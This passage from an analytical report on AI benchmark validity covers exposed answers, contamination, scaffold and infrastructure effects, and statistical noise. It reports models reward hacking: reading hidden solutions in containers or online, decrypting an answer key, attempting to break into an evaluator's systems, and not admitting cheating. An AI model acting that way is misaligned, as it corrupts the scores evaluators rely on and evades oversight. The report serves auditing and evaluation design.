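| Evaluation pipeline | 11 | A sorting program gets the same input in all five timed trials, so stored results could replace the sorting | Use a new, secret input in every trial |
| Hidden state | 8 | The answers for grading a game-playing network are in the agent's own container | Create and keep the test data where only the grader runs |
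| Answer source | 4 | The best known solution to a design problem is public | Use a new or unpublished problem |
| Generation mechanism | 1 | The documents for a search engine always have the same structure | Hide or vary the structure |

The evaluation pipeline and hidden state account for 19 of the 24 because AutoLab's builders made the same two design choices in many tasks. They put files that the grader needs into the agent's container, and they used one fixed workload for both the warm-up and the timed runs. Both choices are convenient, since one container is simpler to build than two and a fixed workload makes timings easy to compare. Because many tasks share these choices, a builder could probably fix several at once by changing how they are set up.

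Shao and colleagues therefore prioritize moving the grader's files and test data out of the agent's reach and generating a fresh, secret workload for every measured run. They also recommend clearing stored data between trials and checking the whole output instead of a summary such as a checksum. With fresh workloads, two agents no longer sort exactly the same numbers, but the difference should be tiny with 50 million numbers per trial. Builders should repeat the audit whenever they change the container, the grader, the harness or the scoring rule.

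The paper's abstract overstates the result when it reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab's tasks. That is the share with an exposure, and the detailed audit found much less reward hacking. In the timed sorting task, the agent wrote a genuine sorting program. In another task, the expected results were in the container, but the agent did the work without looking at them. For the game-playing network, the audit could not establish that the agent had used the answers. The agent most clearly used a shortcut in a task that asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons. It submitted the best published design and got full marks. The 24 tasks counted in the 66.7% also seem to include one with a fault that is not really a shortcut, because its settings can force a score of zero.

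### Does an unused shortcut do any harm?

A test with a shortcut can still produce sound scores if no model takes the shortcut. Closing it then wouldn't change any result, and the builder could spend the time on something else. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that an audit of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, found cheating in only 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), which suggests that the use of shortcuts can be rare in practice.

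Results from the newest models also give this objection some support. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models took shortcuts in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Shao and colleagues reply that a benchmark's validity cannot depend on a current agent declining to use an available shortcut. An agent's honesty is evidence about its own runs, but another agent could still take the shortcut. Other agents could behave very differently on the Gray Swan test, for which Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

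Differences this large can reverse a ranking. Suppose that every task in a benchmark has a shortcut that always works. An agent that can solve 60% of the tasks without the shortcut, and takes it on 0.8% of the rest, scores 60.3%. An agent that can solve only 40%, but takes the shortcut on 50.9% of the rest, scores 70.5%. The second agent ranks higher even though it can solve fewer tasks, and the first agent's infrequent use of the shortcut arguably makes the comparison worse.

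CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, also found large differences between models. Phan and colleagues gave agents hard assignments and planted clues to a forbidden aid, such as another candidate's answer. They counted an agent as cheating if it tried to use the aid, but not if it only found the clue. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Even Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research, though it never cheated in several other categories.

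These rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat on ordinary benchmarks, which may be easier and contain no planted clue. The wording of a task also affects how often models cheat. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when one sentence was changed so that the agent had to show its ability against "other players" instead of beating the best chess algorithms.

The comparisons within CheatBench are more useful for someone running another party's test. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own harness to a general one, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. So a test's builder may truthfully report that no model took a shortcut, while someone using a different harness may see the same model take it almost every time. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues than newer models and acted on fewer of those they found, so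 newer models may take a shortcut that went unused in 2025.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what shortcuts can do to a real measurement. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

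| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

None of these methods measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task properly, and counting it as a success overestimates the model if it couldn't. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

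Telling models not to cheat does not reliably stop them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a 2025 METR experiment in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had likely intended. Phan and colleagues found that short reminders often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

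Reading the transcripts works better but takes more work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does so by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked had attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI believes that no undetected cheating inflated its published results, but it regards its cheating rates as minimums because its automated monitor can miss cases. Models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

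Leaving a model a way to score without doing the task can also cause problems beyond an invalid score. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but only because those systems were well protected.

When a newer model has a low measured cheating rate, such as 0.8%, it is hard to tell whether the model is honest or good at hiding its cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, but warned that if later models showed far fewer violations, they might have learned to hide them better. Removing the answers from the agent's container prevents the model from copying them from there in either case.

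## Could the model have seen the answers?

A model can get a task's answer without solving the task if it saw the answer in training, which is the usual meaning of contamination, or if it finds the answer during the test, on the web or in a file that the builder left in the container. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes the two because one can occur without the other. For example, a task written after a model's release can't have been in its training data, but a model with internet access may still find the answer if somebody has posted it.

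The builder usually can't know what a model saw in training. Developers rarely publish their training data, and a benchmark's tasks can reach a model through copies and discussions that no longer carry the benchmark's name. Exposure during the test is easier to check because it depends only on what the agent can reach, which the runner controls, but runners still miss it. CAISI reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned of the difference from the other evaluators' published transcripts, because it found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation.

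### Dates, markers and new questions

The simplest test for contamination is to compare dates. If an answer became public after the developer finished collecting training data, the model can't have learned it from that data.

Models could have seen the answers to most of the tasks in EVMbench. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released it in February 2026 to measure how well agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Its 120 flaws come from 40 past security audits. The agents have no internet access, so they can't look up the audit reports during the test. But OpenZeppelin (2026), another security company, notes that most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025, while the best models had training cut-offs between May and August 2025. The models had probably read many of the reports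 during training.

It's less clear whether this helped them. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, collected 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent found 65% of the flaws in this set, while the best agent on EVMbench's own tasks found 47.5%, so detection didn't get worse on unseen cases. The comparison is loose, though, because each new case contained a single flaw, serious enough that a thief had already used it.

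The exploitation results look much worse. In the original study, the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. On the new attacks, all 110 attempts by five agents failed. But Peng and colleagues had also made the task harder by requiring agents to gather blockchain data, prepare the tokens for the attack and make a profit, all without hints. Because both the dates and the difficulty changed, the fall to zero can't show how much contamination had contributed.

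OpenZeppelin also looked for errors in the part of EVMbench that models were least likely to have seen, the audits from after August 2025. It found that at least four of the "high-severity" flaws listed there can't be exploited. One supposedly lets an attacker collect two refunds by canceling the same order twice. The second cancellation would fail, because the first erases the order's owner and the program refuses to cancel an order that has no owner. An agent therefore loses credit if it correctly dismisses this flaw instead of reporting it.

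Four faulty items out of 120 can change a detection score by at most 3.3 points. That could swap two closely ranked models, but OpenZeppelin exaggerates when it writes that the four could meaningfully reshape any tool's score. The company sells audits, so it has some interest in finding fault, although anyone can check its arguments against the code. It reviewed only part of the dataset, and the older audits may be no better. Still, other experts have had less time to dispute recent findings, so a builder who picks tasks because they are recent may end up with more errors in the answer key.

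Builders can also add a marker string (or *canary string*), a unique sequence of characters, to a benchmark's files so that developers can exclude any document containing it from training. Evaluators can also use the string to check a model later, because a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a file that included it. EVMbench has such a string in its scripts and hints, but the string can't keep the original audit reports out of training, because they were online without it. It keeps the marked files out only if developers filter for it.

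Another test is to write new tasks of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this for BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of hard-to-find facts for agents that search the web. Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. This doesn't prove that it had memorised the answers, since a model trained on a wide range of text can sometimes guess an obscure answer.

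The researchers then had people write 335 new questions, each of which depended on a little-known fact from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools, and with tools they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about as much effort on both sets, so the new questions don't seem to be much harder. The drop measures how much memory of any kind had raised the BrowseComp scores. That measurement is enough to judge whether an agent can find unfamiliar facts, but not to show that a developer trained on the test.

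### OpenAI's recall probe

In February 2026 OpenAI tried to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to recite SWE-bench Verified from memory. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of a target model. It could change the target's instructions, reword the question or write the opening words of the target's answer. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the target had revealed and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 then adapted its next attempt.

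An interrogator that has the answers can reveal them. A second judge therefore checked each strong case for hints that revealed too much of the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but its examples are not equally convincing. Gemini received only the benchmark's name and a task number, yet it reproduced a repair to the way Django, a web framework, checks usernames. It included the correct line numbers, which a model could hardly guess. GPT-5.2 also received part of the description, which said that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It answered with the exact repair, which makes the function stop early if either the username or the password is missing. The description already implies the username check, and a good programmer might guess the password check.

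Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment, word for word, from the astronomy library Astropy. But the repair deleted those lines, so an agent taking the test can already see them in the unrepaired code. GPT-5's question had also already revealed the purpose of the change. The example shows, unsurprisingly, that Opus 4.5 had trained on Astropy's code, but it is poor evidence that the model knew anything that would help with the task.

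Even strong evidence that a model has memorized answers doesn't show how much contamination raised its score, because the model may have memorized a repair it could have written anyway. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the tasks unaided and has memorized the answers to 10% of all the tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Memorization then helps only on the 3% of tasks that it has memorized and would otherwise have failed, so it scores 73%. If the memorized tasks are mostly easy, the gain is smaller.

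The gain is probably largest on tasks with unfair tests, where knowing the original repair may be the only way to pass. One Django task requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't mention. During an ordinary attempt, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". This is better evidence than the interrogations, because the model used what it remembered while doing the task. OpenAI traces the memory to Django's release notes, which a human Django developer might also have read.

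OpenAI says it has evidence that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen, but gives no figures. It also doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks produced strong recall. The probe is good evidence that Verified is contaminated, but nobody can use it to correct a score.

A model's failure to recall a solution proves even less, because another prompt might have worked, and training on a solution can help a model that can't recite it. OpenAI also left out reasoning models, which tend to score highest. On SWE-Bench Pro, recall was rarer and no model produced a complete gold patch. That was a fair reason to think Pro less contaminated, but the probe covers only what models learned in training.

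### Solutions copied during the test

Any task made from an old bug has a published solution somewhere. On SWE-Bench Pro, the solution was often in the container, which came with the project's full change history, including the later bug fix. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve's audit found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each cheated by reading the solution in more than 12% of the reviewed runs, while most models ignored it.

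Older records suggest that agents used to copy answers only rarely. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's transcripts in 2025 and found that agents had succeeded by looking up the answer in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified.

The largest published effect comes from the coding-tool company Cursor. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of SWE-Bench Pro under standard conditions. Cursor then removed the project history before each run, restored it only for scoring, and blocked the network except for a list of package registries, from which programs download their components. The score fell to 73.0%. Others have cited this as a "14%" fall, but it is 14.1 percentage points, or about 16% of the original score.

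Cursor also had an AI agent read all 731 transcripts without telling it which runs had passed. The agent concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs the model had found the fix on the web, and in 9% it had searched the project history.

Opus 4.8 copied many answers, but without them its score fell only 14 points, to 73%. If it had been unable to solve any of the tasks it looked up, its score would have dropped to about 32%, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks by itself.

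The stricter score may still include some copying, because package registries remained reachable and CAISI had earlier found OpenAI's o3 installing the latest version of a library to read the repaired code. But blocking the network also cuts the agent off from documentation that any programmer would use, so part of the 14-point difference may come from losing legitimate help.

The effect varies a lot between models. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on Pro, while Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark, Composer 2.5 went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 4.5 points behind. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but a company has little reason to invent a result that makes its own product look worst.

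Some of the copying happened because Cursor was using old containers. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed the later history from theirs, but copies downloaded before then still contained it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found the same two routes when it ran SWE-bench Pro and closed them in its own version. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that they may still be open in the official copies in Harbor's registry. CAIS's fix hides the history in another folder of the same container and blocks five GitHub addresses, so an agent that searches the disk or finds the code on another site might still get the answer. Epoch AI's setup for SWE-bench Verified is safer because it deletes the later history and allows no network access.

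Evaluators can't block web access when the task is to search the web. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that agents came across the test's answers on Hugging Face for about 3% of questions in three benchmarks. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%, which changes the score on a whole benchmark by less than half a percentage point.

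Older exam questions leak far more. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined medical questions, which study websites copy widely. On the MedMCQA benchmark, their main agent retrieved pages containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but the highest figure comes from a set of 149 questions, where 4% is about six questions.

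Blocking known sites may not be enough either. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. Encryption helps keep answers out of training data, but an agent that can run code may be able to decrypt them.

### What it costs to keep a test clean

Scale took SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which can require anyone who distributes software built on the code to publish their own source code. It hoped the legal risk would discourage AI developers from training on the projects' code. The licences may do that, but they don't stop an agent from reading the code during a test.

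Replacing the questions regularly works better but takes much more work. For LiveBrowseComp, three people who hadn't written the question tried to solve it, and the builders dropped the question if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Other reviewers checked the answer and confirmed that it depended on recent facts. The builders have to repeat all this work once the facts are old enough to appear in training data, and scores on the new questions aren't directly comparable with scores on the old ones.

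The other option is to keep the test private, but somebody has to write it, pay for it and hold the answers. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. Their contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the funding, and OpenAI gave it shortly before announcing its o3 model. Even then, Epoch AI didn't explain who could see the problems.

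Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except those for a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model but needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

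In a reply to critics in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether such a promise is kept. A developer could also benefit without breaking it, for instance by using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

The held-out problems allow a partial check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers, with the other 53 held out. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems that weren't held out and 42% of those that were. In the hardest tier it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant, but this is only mildly reassuring. With so few held-out problems, the gap in the easier tiers would have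 to reach about 15 points to be significant, so a moderate advantage could go unnoticed.

Published work can also contain the answer to a private problem. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

Secrecy also made FrontierMath's errors harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists only 12 problems as public. In June 2026, after an AI-assisted review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that every model's score rose after the corrections and that the rankings stayed similar.

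Some of these errors had gone uncorrected for about a year and a half. Publishing the problems might not have led to corrections much sooner, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified's public tests came about as long after the benchmark's release. But because those tests were public, several teams could measure their faults independently and argue about the results, whereas for FrontierMath readers have only Epoch AI's count.

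CAISI suggests that evaluators share data on a representative subset of tasks and hold back the rest. Even a small subset can be useful if the builder draws it at random. If 42% of problems contain errors, a random sample of twelve has a more than 99% chance of including at least one faulty problem (1 − 0.58¹²), though someone would still have to notice the error.

Epoch AI's benchmark page now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch AI alone owns the successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The new benchmark consists of unsolved problems, so there were no answers to leak when it launched. A program checks each proposed solution, and Epoch AI retires a problem once somebody solves it. But a model's failure is weak evidence about its ability, because Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems have no solution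 that anyone could find. Any company can buy access to the checking programs, though only OpenAI had done so when the benchmark launched in July 2026.

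## Does the same benchmark give the same score to another runner?

Internet access is one of many settings that a builder may leave to the runner. The runner may also choose the wording of the prompt, the scaffold, the time and memory limits, and the service used to access the model. The software the runner installs may have changed since the builder tested the tasks. Two careful runners can therefore get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

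Scores also vary between runs of the same model with the same setup. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) recorded 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. They varied even at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in a model's choice of words.

### Prompts and answer formats

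GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, so a runner has little to set up. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that four popular programs for running it each use a different prompt, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeats this range but leaves out that the differences were not statistically significant and that Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing the configuration. With 198 questions, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so this experiment can't show whether the prompts mattered.

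How the runner extracts the model's answer can matter more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4o scored about 46% on GPQA when a fixed text pattern extracted its answers, and about 54% when another model extracted them. For GPT-4.1, the difference was less than one point. Switching from the text pattern to a model would therefore shrink GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o by seven or eight points.

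### Scaffolds

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Newer models have overtaken both, so these figures are useful only as evidence of how much a score can depend on the scaffold.

Many comparisons of scaffolds use one run of each, so they cannot separate the scaffold's effect from chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds (which they call "harnesses"): Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. As a control, they repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did rerunning the same set-up, while changing the model changed 26%.

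They also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks from the benchmark. For eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The largest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is that when a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. On the hard tasks, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, so a runner can't correct for a scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

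These differences are mostly small, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's larger ones because Liu and Han tested mature products and aligned some of their settings. They cite another study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Connecting a scaffold badly probably affects a runner's score more than the choice among several good scaffolds does.

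The scaffold's effect on rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, although the second estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577). Across a larger collection of benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that changing the model moved scores over a range about five times as wide as changing the scaffold did.

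### Memory and time

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of computing resources alone. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit.

The builders had recommended an amount of memory for each task but didn't specify how to enforce it. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, while the service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed it briefly. Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the limit reduced this to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

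Once resources exceeded three times the recommended amount, the score rose by almost 4 points, faster than the errors fell, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need no packages, so the memory limit partly determines which model scores higher. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

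Time limits can have a larger effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, a simpler one. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as much time, so Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower. More than half of all failed attempts under the standard limit had run out of time.

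A slow connection to the model can have the same effect as a slow scaffold. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that delays and repeated requests use up the time meant for solving the task. In that paper, removing the limits on time and memory raised scores by 5 to 10 points. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, though they didn't measure this formally.

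Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to reset the limits. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which the best models rarely or never exceed. Its scores should depend less on the runner's equipment, but they are also a weaker measure of how quickly an agent works.

### The service that supplies the model

Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and an outside runner often has to choose one of these hosts. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's chart shows GLM-4.6 scoring around 80% through two hosts and below 40% through two others.

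Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived, returned empty or shortened answers, or allowed shorter responses than they advertised. In another case, the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss never reached the host, so the model performed equally well at low, medium and high. A runner who tested only one setting would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

The extremes overstate the problem for published scores. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally makes sure that no such errors remain in the scores it publishes. But that takes time, and Epoch AI found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models. The first independent scores after a release may therefore be the least reliable.

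### Tasks that the runner leaves out

OpenAI left 23 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks out of several published scores because they didn't run reliably on its machines. Suppose a model scores 70% on the other 477, which is about 334 tasks. If it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 334/500, or about 67%. If it would have solved them all, the score would be 357/500, or about 71%. For a score *s* on *n* of *N* tasks, the bounds are:

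*sn*/*N* ≤ full score ≤ (*sn* + *N* − *n*)/*N*

OpenAI itself gave the lower bound for GPT-4.1, which was 52.1%, compared with a reported score of 54.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) discloses the same omission but gives no bound for GPT-5's 74.9%. By the formula, GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks would be between about 71% and 76%, so a competitor that scored 73% on all 500 could be ahead of or behind GPT-5.

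The true effect is usually much smaller than these bounds. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, which could change a score by up to 3.2 points. But when it recalculated GPT-5 mini's result on a public leaderboard without those tasks, the score fell only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

The reason for leaving out tasks or attempts matters, as well as how many are left out. OpenAI listed the 23 tasks it omitted and explained that their solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. If it means the reference solutions, the choice did not depend on the model under test. Leaving out every attempt that crashed is riskier, because the agent may have caused the crash by using too much memory, and the score would then exclude a real failure.

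### Environments that change after release

A benchmark can also change without anyone editing it. A website closes, a software package gets a new version, or somebody registers a company name that was fictional when the builder chose it. The result is *drift*, a growing difference between the environment the builder tested and the one a later runner gets.

In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026) looked for faults of this kind in 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. All the runs were by agents that operate websites or desktop software. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people independently judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

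| Benchmark | Runs | Real failure | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Broken tasks caused 7 of the 150 failures (4.7%, 95% confidence interval 2.3% to 9.3%). Five of the seven were on AssistantBench, which has agents search the live web. The agents encountered search engines that no longer worked and pages that blocked automated visitors. For example, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google.

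The other two were on OSWorld, where one task asked for the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery. That fault was present at release, so it isn't drift, and drift explains at most about 3% of the failures. Dong and colleagues also warn about expired logins and professional software whose menus change, but they describe no such case among the seven.

The 4.7% is a share of failures, so for an agent that fails half its tasks it would be a little over 2% of the whole benchmark. On AssistantBench alone, broken tasks made up 22% of the failures, though that figure is rough because it comes from only 23 runs. A share that large could noticeably lower a later runner's score.

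Drift was more common in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks, and in 12 of them something outside the task, such as a package or a web page, had changed since release. The simplest way to find such tasks is to rebuild the environment and rerun the reference solution. This was more reliable than asking cheaper AI models to identify drift, since the models often disagreed. But a rerun can miss a change that breaks another valid approach without breaking the reference solution.

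After repairs to all 28 tasks, some agents' scores changed by up to 12 points, and some moved by up to three places among the 19 tested. About 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks came from five tasks whose graders had been rejecting valid solutions, so drift was not the main reason. Terminal-Bench scores, like SWE-Bench Pro scores, need a version number.

### Which differences are too small to interpret

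Liu and Han's repeated runs can be used to estimate how far two scores can differ by chance. Two identical runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks had different results on about 7% of them, or 31 tasks. If either run is equally likely to have succeeded on each of those tasks, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √31, or about 5.6 tasks, which is 1.25 points. Two such runs would then score within about 2.5 points of each other 95% of the time.

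Other teams give similar advice. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported gains of 2 to 3 points may be noise, and Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences below 3 points until the runners have documented and matched their set-ups. For single runs on about 500 tasks, 3 points is a reasonable minimum, but Liu and Han calculate that a real difference must be about 5 points for such a comparison to detect it 80% of the time.

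On a small benchmark, the gap between two scores must be much larger to be statistically significant. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, two runs typically disagreed on about six. Even if the same run passed all six, the resulting 13-point gap would be barely significant.

Leaderboards often show much smaller gaps than these. In September 2026, the testing company Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in the same scaffold. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the first two models are three tasks apart and the last two are one task apart. If the top two were equally good and their results differed on only three tasks, one of them would still solve all three a quarter of the time.

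Averaging several runs reduces score differences due to chance, but not those due to different set-ups. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. If two laboratories used different scaffolds, even a nine-point gap between their models may be only weak evidence of which model is better.

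## Does the score mean what its name says?

Suppose two laboratories run the same model on SWE-bench Verified with identical settings and both get 96%. If the environment and the grader are also sound, the model has repaired 96% of 500 old bugs in Python projects. A company that advertises this as skill in "software engineering" is making a broader claim that needs separate evidence. Scores named after reasoning or safety also need evidence that they measure those things.

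### Four kinds of evidence

Experts can start by reading the tasks. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), two reviewers independently judged the same 50 items from each benchmark. An item passed only if both found that at least one step in a reasonable solution required the ability the benchmark was supposed to test. This is a low bar, because a history question that ends in one subtraction would count as arithmetic, although most models that fail it will fail on the history. With only 50 items, nearly 6% of the whole benchmark could be off target even if every item passes, since a random sample of that size would miss all the off-target items about 5% of the time (0.942⁵⁰). Reviewers who see only the existing items also can't easily notice what is missing, such as code review in a test of software engineering.

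Agreement with other measures of the same thing is a second kind of evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of four mathematics benchmarks, including MATH and FrontierMath. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree. The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, in which model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* is:

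*x*ᵢⱼ = λⱼ*f*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

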